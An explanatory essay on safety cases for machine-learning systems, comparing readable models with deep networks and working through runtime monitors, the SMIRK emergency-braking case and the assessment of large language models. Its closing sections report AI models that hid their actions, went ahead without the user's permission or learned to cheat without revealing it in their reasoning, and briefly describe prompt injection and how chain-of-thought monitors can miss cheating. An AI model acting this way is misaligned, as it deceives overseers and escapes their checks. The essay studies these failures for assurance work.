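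Logistic regression compares better with more complex models on calibration. In *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, Ebrahim (2026) simulated patients whose true risks were known. The newest version of TabPFN was about as close to the true risks as a penalised logistic regression in 44 of 48 scenarios. It was clearly closer in the other four, all of which had only 200 training patients and a rare outcome. However, the tolerance for treating results as equally close was so wide that even the true risks counted as no better than the regression in 12 scenarios.

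Ebrahim also drew 1,000 scenarios at random. Each of the three pretrained networks was clearly better than the regression in 25% to 38% of the scenarios it ran on, mostly those with few patients and many inputs. None was clearly worse in any scenario. On real data, none of the models stayed calibrated when the outcome was much more or less common in the new population. Adjusting the predictions with data from 500 local patients largely fixed this for both the regression and the networks.

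Outside medicine, the gap looks larger. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, compared 16 kinds of model on 51 tabular datasets, using the Elo system from chess. A default random forest has a rating of 1,000, and a lead of 400 points means an expected ten wins for every loss:

| Model | Rating | Expected wins against the best network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, tuned | 919 | 2% |
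| Random forest, default settings | 1,000 | 4% |
| Additive model | 1,292 | 17% |
| Best network | 1,569 | – |

The additive model is of the same kind as the one for pneumonia. It would beat the linear model on about 90% of datasets, so engineers who want a readable model should try it before a linear one. But Elo ratings depend on how often a model wins, not by how much. A network that was better by 0.001 on every dataset would get the same rating as one that was better by 0.1. Erickson and colleagues also left out datasets with distribution shifts, so the ratings don't show which models perform best under new conditions.

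Studies that pool results from different papers are harder to interpret. *The Ceiling Is in the Channel* (2026) gives typical scores of 0.78 to 0.80 for logistic regression and 0.84 to 0.88 for deep learning on tabular medical data, but notes that the diseases, inputs and tests also differ between studies. For deaths after treatment for a heart attack, *Comparing the Performance of Machine Learning Models and Conventional Risk Scores* reports an AUC of 0.88 for machine learning and 0.79 for established risk scores. The established risk scores come from older studies, so newer data may explain part of the gap. A fair comparison would fit a logistic regression to the same patients as the machine learning models.

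### Images, speech and language

With images, the problem for simple models is much more basic. Consider four black-and-white pictures, where black is 0 and white is 1:

- **A:** a pedestrian in white on a black road
- **B:** the same pedestrian in black on a white road
- **C:** an empty black road
- **D:** an empty white road

In A and B together, each pixel is black once and white once. The same is true of C and D. An additive model gives each pixel its own contribution, so

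score(A) + score(B) = score(C) + score(D)

The model therefore can't score both pictures with a pedestrian higher than both pictures of an empty road, whatever curves it learns, and neither can a linear model. Recognising the pedestrian depends on how neighbouring pixels compare, which is an interaction.

Linear models have a similar problem with raw sound. Reversing the sign of every value in a recording doesn't change how it sounds, but a linear model's scores for the two versions always add up to 2b₀, so if one is above the intercept b₀, the other is below it. The tyre-noise classifier avoided this because its engineers first turned the sound into features. In language, a model that only counts words can't distinguish "the car hit the van" from "the van hit the car".

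The simpler model can be much less accurate on images. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the best ordinary network in Bunzel's comparison classifies 99.5% correctly, while a logistic regression on the raw pixels typically gets about 40% right. Rudin accepts that deep learning has a major advantage in computer vision, though she believes developers can build some forms of interpretability into these networks without losing accuracy.

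### Models that are only partly readable

Several designs try to combine a network's accuracy with a simple model's readability. Each of them leaves some part of the calculation unreadable.

A simple model can also be applied to features that a network has learned. For example, the network turns an image into 512 numbers, and a logistic regression classifies the image from these. Most image classifiers already work much like this, because their last layer is a logistic regression extended to several classes. An engineer can see that feature 212 adds 0.7 to the score for "pedestrian", but not what the feature means. As with prototype classifiers built on a deep network, the exact sensitivity limit covers only changes in the features, not in the image. The design has practical advantages if the network stays fixed, because engineers can retrain the regression alone and, with a squared penalty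 on its weights, always get the same result from the same data.

Prototype networks compare parts of a new image with stored parts of training images. The output might be "pedestrian, because this region resembles the legs in that photograph". A person can look at both regions but can't see why the network rated them as similar, because it measures similarity using features it learned in training. It may have matched the shadow under the legs. Engineers can test this by removing the shadow and running the network again.

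**Concept networks** first predict properties that people have named, such as "has wheels" or "is on the road", and then apply a simple model to them. People still can't read the step from pixels to concepts, but engineers can test it separately if they have labels for each concept. The eye-disease system that maps the retina is similar, but its second step is also a network.

Errors in the concepts carry over to the decision. If a decision needs three concepts, each right 99% of the time with independent errors, about 3% of decisions involve at least one wrong concept. The concept values can also contain hidden information. If the network passes on 0.91 for "wheels" instead of "yes", it may learn to encode something other than wheels in the exact value. Passing on only "yes" or "no" removes most of this hidden information but may lower accuracy.

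Distillation trains a small decision tree to copy a network's answers. If engineers replace the network with the tree, they can read the whole model, but the safety case has to use the tree's failure rate. Suppose the network gives a wrong yes-or-no answer on 0.1% of inputs and the tree disagrees with it on 2%. The tree is then wrong on between 1.9% and 2.1% of inputs, about twenty times the network's error rate.

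If engineers keep the network and use the tree only to explain it, the network stays unreadable, and Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations applies to the 2% of inputs where the tree and the network disagree. For images, a single pixel also carries too little information about what is in the picture to be a useful split. If the tree splits on the network's features instead, nobody can tell what the splits mean.

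## How is a safety case made when a deep network is needed?

No simple model recognises pedestrians in camera images accurately enough, and the partly readable designs leave the hardest step unreadable. A safety case for such a system has to rely less on inspecting the weights and more on limits on where the system may operate, on tests, and on other components that catch the network's errors.

### Three classes of AI technology

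In 2024 ISO/IEC published the technical report TR 5469 for engineers who want to use AI in safety functions. Mature functional safety standards don't deal with AI, and some forbid it. The report offers an example of a scheme that sorts AI technology into three classes:

- **Class I:** engineers can develop and review it with the existing safety standards.
- **Class II:** the existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify extra requirements and methods that make up the difference.
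- **Class III:** nobody knows a set of methods that would reduce the risk far enough.

A class applies to one element of a system. The code libraries that carry out a network's arithmetic can be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

Simple linear functions and neural networks differ mainly in how easily people can review their parameters. If an engineer sets the weights of a simple linear function by hand, a reviewer can compare them with what engineers know about the task, so the function can be Class I. ISO/IEC also allows Class I when a computer has fitted the weights, provided that people analyse and verify them afterwards. For a model that predicts ice, a reviewer could check that a higher temperature lowers the score and by how much. The parameters of a neural network are often too complex for such a review, because they need not correspond to any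 human line of reasoning.

A model of a simple type doesn't always belong in Class I. ISO/IEC warns that decision trees, traditionally considered explainable, quickly reach a complexity that "defies understanding" in real applications. It points to methods that produce smaller trees for experts to review. The class definitions set no size limit, so an assessor has to find out whether anyone has understood the particular model.

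The scheme also considers what the AI component does:

| Usage level | Role of the AI component | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, can make decisions automatically | Emergency braking |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, makes no automatic decisions | Diagnosing a worn sensor |
| B1, B2 | Used only while engineers develop the system, with or without automatic decisions in the resulting function | Choosing test cases |
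| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | Changing how often a safety system has to act |
| D | Separated so well that it can't affect the safety function | A voice assistant on its own computer |

Existing standards are enough for Class I components at every level, and for components of every class at level D. At levels A to C, a Class II component needs extra requirements, and the scheme offers no way to use a Class III component. Engineers can sometimes redesign the system to give a deep network a less critical role, though they can't make the network itself readable.

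### The rules in 2026

ISO/IEC TR 5469 is still the current edition, according to its catalogue entry. Its planned successor, TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, has three parts. Part 1 is to set requirements, part 2, as proposed, gives guidance, and part 3 contains examples. The comment period for a committee draft of part 3 closed in April 2026. The proposed scope of the series covers all types of AI technology unless a passage specifies otherwise, and includes details on machine learning. It doesn't mention separate rules for simple models and deep networks.

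Road vehicles have their own document, ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024. The EU Aviation Safety Agency is working on rules for aircraft. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), written by experts from aviation, rail and the car industry, lists seven challenges in certifying any model that finishes learning before it goes into service, including explainability, robustness and data quality. According to the paper, linear models are easy to interpret and have good mathematical properties, but perform poorly on complex problems.

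AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a widely used British guideline developed by the University of York, also applies the same steps to any learned component. It has six stages, from defining the scope to putting the model into the finished system, and calls for 34 pieces of documentation. Some stages should be easier to pass for a logistic regression than for a deep network.

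After their work on tyre noise, Burton and colleagues wanted standards to set different requirements for different types of model. The classes in TR 5469 partly do this, but they depend on whether people can review a particular model, which seems a better criterion than its type.

### Four categories of evidence

Burton sorts the evidence for a learned model into four categories:

- **Direct measurement:** how often the system fails in representative tests.
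- **Weaknesses of the model:** which conditions cause errors, how the errors are distributed and how small changes affect the output.
- **Measures during operation:** components that detect errors or prevent them from doing harm.
- **Measures during design:** changes to the operating domain, the training data or the model itself.

Burton expects engineers to work through this list several times, because one category alone is usually not convincing. Suppose a detector misses pedestrians in 1% of test images. The engineers find that 80% of these errors occur at dusk, although only 10% of the images were taken then. They could collect more images taken at dusk, add a radar or restrict the system to full daylight.

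The restriction would reduce the failure rate from 1% to about 0.22%, because the remaining images contain a fifth of the errors. The network doesn't have to improve, but drivers lose the system for a tenth of the time. The safety case also has to show that the system switches itself off at dusk. A light sensor with a fixed threshold could trigger the switch-off, and engineers can review the sensor with existing standards.

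The distribution of the errors over time matters too. If a detector misses a pedestrian in one image out of five, a filter that combines several images can correct the error, but if the detector misses the pedestrian in five images in a row, the filter has no detections to combine. Two networks with the same average error rate can therefore differ a lot in safety.

Burton points out that false alarms are often easier to catch during operation than missed pedestrians. A plausibility check can reject a supposed pedestrian who moves ten metres between two images. When the network misses a pedestrian, there is no detection to check, so the system needs another source of information, such as a radar. He therefore suggests that training a network to miss fewer people may be better, even if it produces more false alarms.

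### What a monitor can take over

A runtime monitor is a separate component that checks inputs or outputs and can trigger a safe response. Its coverage is the share of dangerous errors that it catches, so

remaining failure rate = error rate of the network × (1 − coverage)

If the safety case allows one dangerous failure in 10,000 inputs and the monitor catches 90% of the network's errors, the network can be allowed one error in 1,000 inputs. Engineers can show this with about 3,000 error-free tests, whereas they would need about 30,000 to show the original target directly.

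But the engineers also have to show that the monitor catches 90% of errors. For 95% confidence, it must catch all of 29 independent errors, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. If the network makes one error in 1,000 inputs, producing 29 errors takes about 29,000 tests, which is more than the 27,000 that the monitor was supposed to save. Engineers can provoke errors with difficult images, but then they need a reason to believe that the monitor catches naturally occurring errors equally well. Burton also wants them to argue the coverage separately for each type of error, since a monitor that is good at spotting dirty lenses may miss errors caused by unusual clothing.

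An input monitor checks whether an image resembles the training data, and an output monitor checks whether the answer lies within known limits. Some monitors use the network's own confidence, but ISO/IEC warns that classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence. If the monitor is itself a neural network, the engineers have to show that it is independent enough of the network it checks.

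False alarms limit how strict a monitor can be. A monitor that checks ten images a second and wrongly rejects 1% of them raises a false alarm every ten seconds on average. If the car brakes each time, few people will want to drive it, and the cars behind may crash into it.

### When two components fail together

Engineers can also use two detectors and brake if either of them reports a pedestrian. If each misses 1% of pedestrians and their errors are independent, both miss the same person in 0.01 × 0.01, or one case in 10,000. In general, for two detectors with the same miss rate p,

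probability that both miss = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the detectors always fail together. Even a small correlation matters a great deal:

| Correlation between the errors | Both detectors miss a pedestrian |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 920 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 200 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 |

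Two detectors' errors can easily be correlated even if neither detector influences the other. Suppose 5% of images show fog, each detector misses 20% of pedestrians in fog, and neither misses anyone in clear weather. Each then has an overall miss rate of 1%. If their errors within fog are independent, they both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of pedestrians in fog, which is 0.2% of pedestrians overall. That is twenty times the 0.01% expected if their errors were independent across all images.

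ISO/IEC recommends making redundant components as different as possible, for instance by using separate development teams, training data, labelling rules, hardware and sensors. Different sensors probably help most in this example, because fog affects a camera much more than a radar. Two networks trained on the same photographs are likely to make some of the same mistakes, even if different teams built them. This can also happen when the training data is separate. In Szegedy and colleagues' experiment, the same adversarial examples fooled networks trained on different halves of the data.

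So a safety case can't just multiply the two detectors' failure rates. To show by testing alone that both detectors fail together less than once in 10,000 inputs, engineers again need about 30,000 tests without a joint failure. ISO/IEC suggests using simulation to show that redundant networks have no common causes of failure, but this only covers causes that the simulator can reproduce.

### Keeping the network inside a simple rule

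The most convincing way to compensate for an unreadable network is to let a readable component enforce safety. For example, a network might choose a vehicle's speed while a simple rule limits it to

v ≤ √(2 × a × d)

Here d is the distance to the nearest obstacle and a is the deceleration the brakes can achieve. With a = 5 m/s² and d = 40 m, the limit is 20 m/s, or 72 km/h; with d = 10 m, it is 10 m/s. If the obstacle stands still, the vehicle can always stop in time, whatever speed the network outputs. The safety case then depends on the rule, the distance sensor and the brakes, all of which engineers know how to check. The calculation must subtract from d the distance the vehicle covers before the brakes respond, and use a lower value of a on wet roads.

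The rule has to intervene while the vehicle can still reach a safe state, since it can't stop instantly. The rule must also leave the network some freedom. ISO/IEC warns that if the limits are too tight, the network ends up imitating the limiter, and there is little point in having the network.

A human supervisor is a weaker fallback. ISO/IEC gives the example of a driver who doesn't notice black ice, can't understand why the automated car is going so slowly, and takes over.

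Nobody has a simple rule of this kind for pedestrian detection. A rule to brake for every object the radar detects would make the car brake for traffic cones, and a rule never to brake would make the system pointless. The network therefore has to make a safety-related decision itself.

### A complete case: SMIRK

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a safety case for such a network in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, along with the software and data. SMIRK is an emergency braking system for pedestrians that exists only in a driving simulator. The Swedish research institute RISE built it with several engineering companies, and its developers state that nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle.

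They chose a very narrow operating domain. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road, in clear weather with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and never more than one pedestrian. The system works in these steps:

1. The radar finds an object that the car will hit in less than four seconds.
2. A deep network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. It is a standard object detector, YOLOv5s, with 191 layers and about 7.5 million parameters.
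3. If the network finds one, a second network checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data.
4. A set of simple rules rejects impossible results, such as a flying pedestrian.
5. If everything agrees, the car brakes as hard as it can.

The second network is an autoencoder, which compresses an image to 1,024 numbers and then tries to reconstruct the original from them. It learns to do this well for images like those in its training data. If the average squared difference between the original and the reconstruction is above 0.004, SMIRK treats the object as unfamiliar and doesn't brake.

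The developers considered two hazards. The car may miss a pedestrian, which can be fatal, but the driver still has a chance to brake. Or it may brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which they call ghost braking. This can also be fatal, and the driver can't prevent it. The autoencoder protects only against ghost braking, because it runs only after the first network has reported a pedestrian.

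The case follows AMLAS and contains all 34 pieces of documentation that AMLAS requires. None of them explains how the network recognises a pedestrian, and neither network produces explanations for its outputs. The developers instead wrote detailed requirements for the data and the results, and people from the participating organisations formally inspected the main specifications. One company led the development of the networks and another tested them.

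The team generated all the images with scripts. The training data showed two men and a woman in ordinary or business clothes, plus a few cylinders as non-pedestrian examples. The final tests used a businesswoman, a boy, a male construction worker, cubes and pyramids, none of which the networks had been given before. This is a stricter test than using new pictures of the same people.

### What the tests found

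The final tests used 208,884 images. In this table, the check is the autoencoder:

| | Limit in the results | Network alone | Network with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

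The network alone produced too many false detections. The check solved this by rejecting every cube and pyramid, but it also rejected many people. Within 80 metres, it removed 307 false detections and 2,762 correct ones. Borg and colleagues conclude that the complete system meets all its requirements.

The false detection rate of 0.21% makes the network look better than it is. Only about 5,900 of the 158,000 images within 80 metres contain no pedestrian, and the figures for each type of object imply that nearly all of the 307 removed detections were of shapes. The network alone therefore detected a pedestrian in about 5% of the images without one. On a real road, where most objects aren't pedestrians, the 5% rate would matter more than the 0.21%.

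Another problem with the last row of the table is that it allows 3% of sequences to fail, while the written requirement allows only 1%. The requirement is that in 99% of sequences, the network must not miss a pedestrian in more than one of the five images. With the check, 2.3% of sequences fail, so the system meets the 3% limit but violates the written requirement.

The check also wrongly rejects some people far more often than others. Across all distances, adding it raised the number of images in which the construction worker was missed from 54 to 2,600, but raised the businesswoman's number only from 74 to 87. The worker accounts for 92% of the people the check wrongly rejected, perhaps because nobody in the training data wore work clothes.

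Borg and colleagues don't list the worker's miss rate within 50 metres, but their other figures allow an estimate. The system missed a pedestrian in 2,927 images at that range. The boy accounts for 249 of these and the businesswoman for at most 87, which leaves at least 2,591 for the worker. He took part in the same scripted scenarios as the other two, so he should appear in about a third of the 92,592 images. His miss rate is therefore more than 8%, above the limit of 7%. The limit applies to all pedestrians together, but the system must also meet a separate requirement to identify people whatever they look like. The team examined children as the most difficult group and found that the system met the limits for them.

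A wrong rejection also has lasting consequences, because SMIRK follows the rule "once an anomaly, always an anomaly". If the check rejects the worker in the first image after the radar alarm, the car won't brake for him even if he is clearly visible in the next ten images. The rule helps prevent ghost braking, because a cone that has been rejected once can't trigger braking in a later image.

### Driving tests in the simulator

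The team also ran the whole system in 25 driving scenarios with pedestrians and 13 with shapes, and repeated them with small random changes. The car never braked for a shape. It started to brake for every pedestrian as soon as the radar raised the alarm, but in two of the 25 original scenarios it still hit the person. In one, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car had barely slowed from 16 m/s by the time of impact. In the other, it had slowed from 11 to about 3 m/s. Both count as passes because the requirement is to brake, not to avoid the collision.

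These tests are too few to reveal a problem like the one with the construction worker. He appears in four of the scenarios, or eight tests with the repeats. If the car failed to brake for him 8% of the time, it would pass all eight tests about half the time, assuming the tests are independent. For pedestrians in general, 50 independent tests without a failure only show that the failure rate is below about 6%.

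The much larger number of images doesn't solve this. The 208,884 images come from about 1,900 scripted scenarios, or around 110 images per scenario, and many are almost identical. Only three different people appear in the whole dataset.

### The limits that the developers state

Borg and colleagues acknowledge many weaknesses. The simulated world contains only what the scripts put there, so very little varies apart from moving clouds. A real road has signposts, animals, shadows and bushes that a network might mistake for a person. The team doesn't know how to specify a good set of such examples for a simulator.

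The radar is also simplified. All pedestrians reflect its signal in the same way, and so do all the shapes. The developers acknowledge that more realistic signals might have changed the results of the driving tests.

At close range, the autoencoder couldn't reliably distinguish cylinders from people, so the developers switched it off for objects within 10 metres. They had originally fed it the whole image, which looked promising for detecting nightfall or heavy fog but didn't reveal small objects. The final version processes only the area around the detected object. SMIRK has probably lost some of its ability to detect when it has left its operating domain, and a safety case for a real car would need another component to do this.

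The safety case also leaves out deliberate attacks. The developers expect the parts about data and about installing the model to change most for a real vehicle. The 93% target comes from an example in AMLAS. The team confirmed that SMIRK could work with this target, but did not derive it from an acceptable number of accidents.

### Can a safety case be written for anything?

Critics of safety cases object that people arguing that their own system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and that with enough effort a team can write a plausible case for almost any system. Defenders usually reply that a safety case states its claims and assumptions openly, so others can challenge them.

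SMIRK gives the critics some support. Its developers worked carefully, used a recognised guideline and had a separate company run the tests. They still reported that the system met every requirement, even though one result exceeded the written limit and the system missed one of the three test pedestrians far more often than the others. The 34 documents didn't prevent this, and a team that only wanted approval could have produced documents that looked much the same.

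The same example also supports the reply. Anyone can compare the written requirement with the limit in the results, and subtract the misses for the boy and the businesswoman from the total. Readers can do this only because the developers published their requirements and their results for each group. If the developers had stated only that the system was "sufficiently accurate", readers could not have made either check.

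Few companies publish that much. Borg and colleagues found that their industrial partners were very reluctant to be named anywhere that might suggest liability, and removed most of the information about who had contributed what. A regulator or an independent assessor usually has to check the safety case for a commercial product. The assessor needs the detailed results as well as the argument, and enough time and independence to try to refute it.

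*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* describes one way to make this easier, which is to attach a separate confidence argument to important steps of a safety case. Each confidence argument gives the reasons to believe the step, lists the remaining doubts and explains why they are tolerable. For SMIRK's claim that the test images represent the pedestrians in its operating domain, the doubts would have to include that the images show only three pedestrians. An author who had written that down would find it hard to avoid looking at the results for each one.

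Other methods assign a probability to each step and combine these into a total. According to the study, such figures are uncertain and subjective. A list of doubts is more useful than a total of 97% to an assessor deciding what to test next, although the total may look more objective.

The study also reports significant debate about whether anyone can make a convincing case for complex functions such as camera-based obstacle detection. According to the study, the tyre-noise case is convincing because the team could determine important properties of the model and its surroundings with high certainty. SMIRK's developers gain similar certainty about the surroundings by allowing almost nothing on the road, so they can list every object that may appear. A manufacturer who wants to sell a car with such a system can't make such a list.

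## What changes when the model is a large language model?

SMIRK's developers could list every object that might appear on their simulated road, but nobody can list everything people might ask a large language model, the kind of deep network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the text so far. To write an answer, it predicts one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers usually train it further by rewarding good answers and completed tasks, a method called reinforcement learning.

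No simple model can replace a general-purpose language model. In a table of the most likely next token after every sequence of five tokens, each row would be easy to read, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would require about 3 × 10²³ rows. A simple model can still be a viable alternative for a narrow task, such as sorting complaints into ten categories, and engineers should compare the two as they would for any other task.

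Burton's safety contract is also hard to write. Its assumptions would have to allow almost any text, and its guarantees would have to define a good answer to almost any request. A company can narrow the operating domain by giving the model one job. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* gives the example of a system that evaluates tenders for a government. Even then, experts may disagree about the right score for a bid.

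When there are no agreed answers, developers often argue that the system is no worse than the people or software it replaces, which nobody formally certified either. This comparison can hide a serious fault. Suppose officials wrongly reject 5% of good bids and the model wrongly rejects 4%. If small firms submit 10% of the good bids and all the model's errors fall on them, it rejects 40% of their good bids.

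### Changing the wording

A Lipschitz constant is useful only if engineers can measure how large an input change is. For text, the number of changed letters is a poor measure. "Can I take these tablets with alcohol?" and "Can I take these tablets without alcohol?" differ by three letters but may need opposite answers. "Is it OK to drink while I'm on this medicine?" shares few words with the first question but needs the same answer. A guarantee that no three-letter change alters the output would therefore be dangerous, as a similar guarantee was in the example of the distant pedestrian.

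The network converts each token into a list of numbers, and engineers could compute a sensitivity bound for changes to those numbers. But most points between two such lists don't correspond to any token, and the distance between two lists isn't a reliable measure of how much the meaning has changed.

Engineers can reword or reformat each test question without changing its meaning and count how often the model's answer changes. The number of runs grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no choices about layout, such as whether to number the questions, give 1,024 formats, so running 1,000 questions in every format takes about a million runs. Testing different wordings of each question as well would take even more.

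Suppose a model answers 96% of the questions correctly in format A, 95% in B and 79% in C. The average is 90%, but that may not be the accuracy any user gets. If the product always puts the user's question into format A, the safety case can use the 96% figure, as long as it fixes the format along with the weights. If users write their own prompts, some may get accuracy closer to 79%. Even if the model is 90% accurate in each of two formats, its answers can differ on up to a fifth of the questions, because it may get a different tenth wrong in each format.

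*A Structured Approach* warns that changing the prompting setup can qualitatively alter a model's behaviour. Some failures appear only in tests that resemble real use. One is prompt injection, where the model follows an instruction hidden in a document it was only supposed to read. An attacker can also search for harmful wordings, as with adversarial images, so testing with innocent rewordings does not establish a limit on what an attack can do.

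### The same prompt, different answers

A language model gives each possible next token a score s. The system usually converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random:

probability of token i is proportional to exp(sᵢ / T)

T is the temperature. With two tokens, scored 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73% at T = 1 and 99.995% at T = 0.1. Engineers can turn off the random draw and always take the highest-scoring token. In principle, a network with fixed weights then gives the same answer every time, but in practice the answer can still vary.

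The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right. It rounds 100.4 to 100, adds the other 0.4 and gets 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order in which its chips add numbers. If two tokens have almost equal scores, the different rounding can change which one scores higher. The network then continues from a different text, so one changed token can lead to a completely different answer.

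Engineers can write the software so that the order of the sums doesn't depend on other users' requests, though this may make it slower. Otherwise, they should run each test prompt several times, even with the random draw turned off. If a prompt leads to a dangerous answer in 1% of runs, they need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once.

The safety case for an ordinary deep network assumes that the company can freeze the version it tested. A company that uses another firm's large language model can't do this, because the supplier may update the model without notice.

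### Average loss and particular abilities

One property of language models is unusually predictable before training. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. For a given training method, the loss on new text usually follows a scaling law, which for computing power C can take the form

loss = E + k / C^α

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Engineers estimate k and α from smaller models. As an invented example, suppose E is 0.5, α is 0.15 and the current loss is 0.9. A hundred times more computing power would halve the removable part from 0.4 to 0.2, so the loss would fall to 0.7.

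A forecast of the loss doesn't say what the model will be able to do. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published in November 2026, gives the loss of several models on the company's own program code, under the name log-perplexity. Assuming natural logarithms, it converts into a typical probability for the right token:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Ability that appeared |
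|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | New results on open problems in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki says it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects further transformative abilities in the last range, but doesn't know what they will be, and OpenAI may not be testing for them yet.

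The loss also misses much of what happens after the first stage of training. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although almost three years separate them. GPT-5.2 is better mainly because of later training and written reasoning. The comparison is also flawed because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between some of the models. A text with a total loss of 100 has a loss per token of 1.0 if it is divided into 100 tokens, but 1.25 if it is divided into 80.

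A gradual improvement in accuracy per step can produce a sudden ability. If a task has 50 steps and the model gets each right 90% of the time, it completes the task 0.5% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the task 60% of the time. Conversely, a model can become much worse in rare cases with little change in its average loss. If the loss rose by 10 on one token in a million, the average would rise by only 0.00001.

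Rare failures matter more in long tasks. A model that takes an unwanted action once in 10,000 steps has a 39% chance of doing so at least once in a task of 5,000 steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that a model trained for long tasks had failed during internal use in new ways that pre-deployment tests hadn't captured. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and later restored limited access.

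Newer versions of a large language model don't improve in every respect. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes an interview according to which the model did worse than its predecessor on honesty about its own actions and sometimes went ahead without asking the user for permission. OpenAI hopes to train future models from the same base model. The base model's loss is the same for every version made from it, so it can't be used to predict which version will be honest.

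### Looking inside the network

Each layer of a language model uses long lists of numbers to represent the text so far. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, probably because the network stores more concepts than a list has numbers. Many researchers think a concept corresponds to a direction, a particular pattern across the whole list.

To find these directions, researchers train a second, much smaller network called a sparse autoencoder. It rebuilds h as a sum of features:

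h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a_m d_m

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction, and aᵢ is how strongly that feature is active. Training makes the rebuilt list close to h while penalising the sum of the activations, so that only a few features are active at once. People then read the texts that activate a feature most and name the feature, for example "legal language".

When several combinations of directions reproduce h equally well, the penalty also favors the one with the smallest total activation. Suppose h is (2.1, 2.1) and the possible directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). Then h could be 2.1 times the first direction plus 2.1 times the second, or 3 times the third. The activations add up to 4.2 in the first case and 3 in the second, so training favors the third direction. If the network had stored two separate concepts, the autoencoder would show a single concept that the network didn't store.

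An **attribution graph** traces how a model's features lead to its answer to one prompt. For the prompt "the currency of the country where Kraków lies", it might show that features for "Kraków" activate a feature for "Poland", which raises the score of "złoty". Researchers can test this by replacing the "Poland" feature with one for "Japan" and checking whether the answer becomes "yen". A graph that passes this test is better evidence than a saliency map that merely looks sensible.

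The graph still describes a simplified copy of the network. Error terms stand for whatever the features don't reconstruct, and if these terms are large, the graph leaves out much of the calculation. Common versions also hold fixed which earlier words the network draws on, so they don't explain why it draws on those words. A reviewer who understands how the network handles the Kraków prompt doesn't know whether it handles other cities the same way.

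*A Structured Approach* states that nobody can interpret the internal mechanisms of large networks in causal terms. This is fair for a whole model, which is what a safety case makes claims about. When studying a single prompt, however, researchers can change a feature and observe the effect, so the statement is too broad.

### A simple model with unreadable inputs

A linear probe is a logistic regression that takes h as its input. To build one for dishonesty, researchers collect honest and dishonest answers, record h for each, and fit the weights. Like any logistic regression, the probe has an exact sensitivity limit, but the limit covers only changes in h, and a small change in wording can change h a lot. People can also see the probe's weights but can't interpret most of them, because nobody knows what most of the numbers in h mean.

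A large weight may only cancel a disturbance in another number, as with Haufe's brain recordings. A successful probe shows that h contains information about dishonesty, or about something that accompanied it in the training examples. If every dishonest answer in the training set followed an instruction to lie, the probe may have learned to detect the instruction.

Even an accurate probe is hard to use when dishonest answers are rare. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is dishonest, and the probe catches 99% of dishonest answers but wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. Only about one in a hundred flagged answers would be dishonest. A safety case needs test results at a realistic rate of dishonesty, as with SMIRK's false detections.

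### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps become part of the network's input, so they can affect the answer, unlike a saliency map, which another program produces afterwards. They can still omit the real reasons for the answer, because the network also calculates each token within its layers, and the written steps may not show those calculations.

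OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. For example, a model that writes in its reasoning that it will cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats without writing this.

The reasoning is therefore much stronger evidence when it reveals a problem than when it doesn't. Suppose a model cheats in 1% of runs, and honest runs never look suspicious. How reassuring a clean record is depends on how often cheating shows up in the text:

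| Share of cheating runs that the reasoning reveals | Chance of cheating when the reasoning looks clean |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01% |
| 90% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 0.9% |

Developers can estimate the first column only from cheating they already know about, for instance in tests that tempt the model to cheat. The share may be lower for kinds of cheating that nobody has thought to test for.

Training can also make the reasoning less revealing. If a grader rewards reasoning that looks harmless, the model may learn to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning. OpenAI discovered that some of its automated graders accidentally had access to the reasoning during reinforcement learning. The company argued that this access had no easily measured effect on the rewards, and that its monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages.

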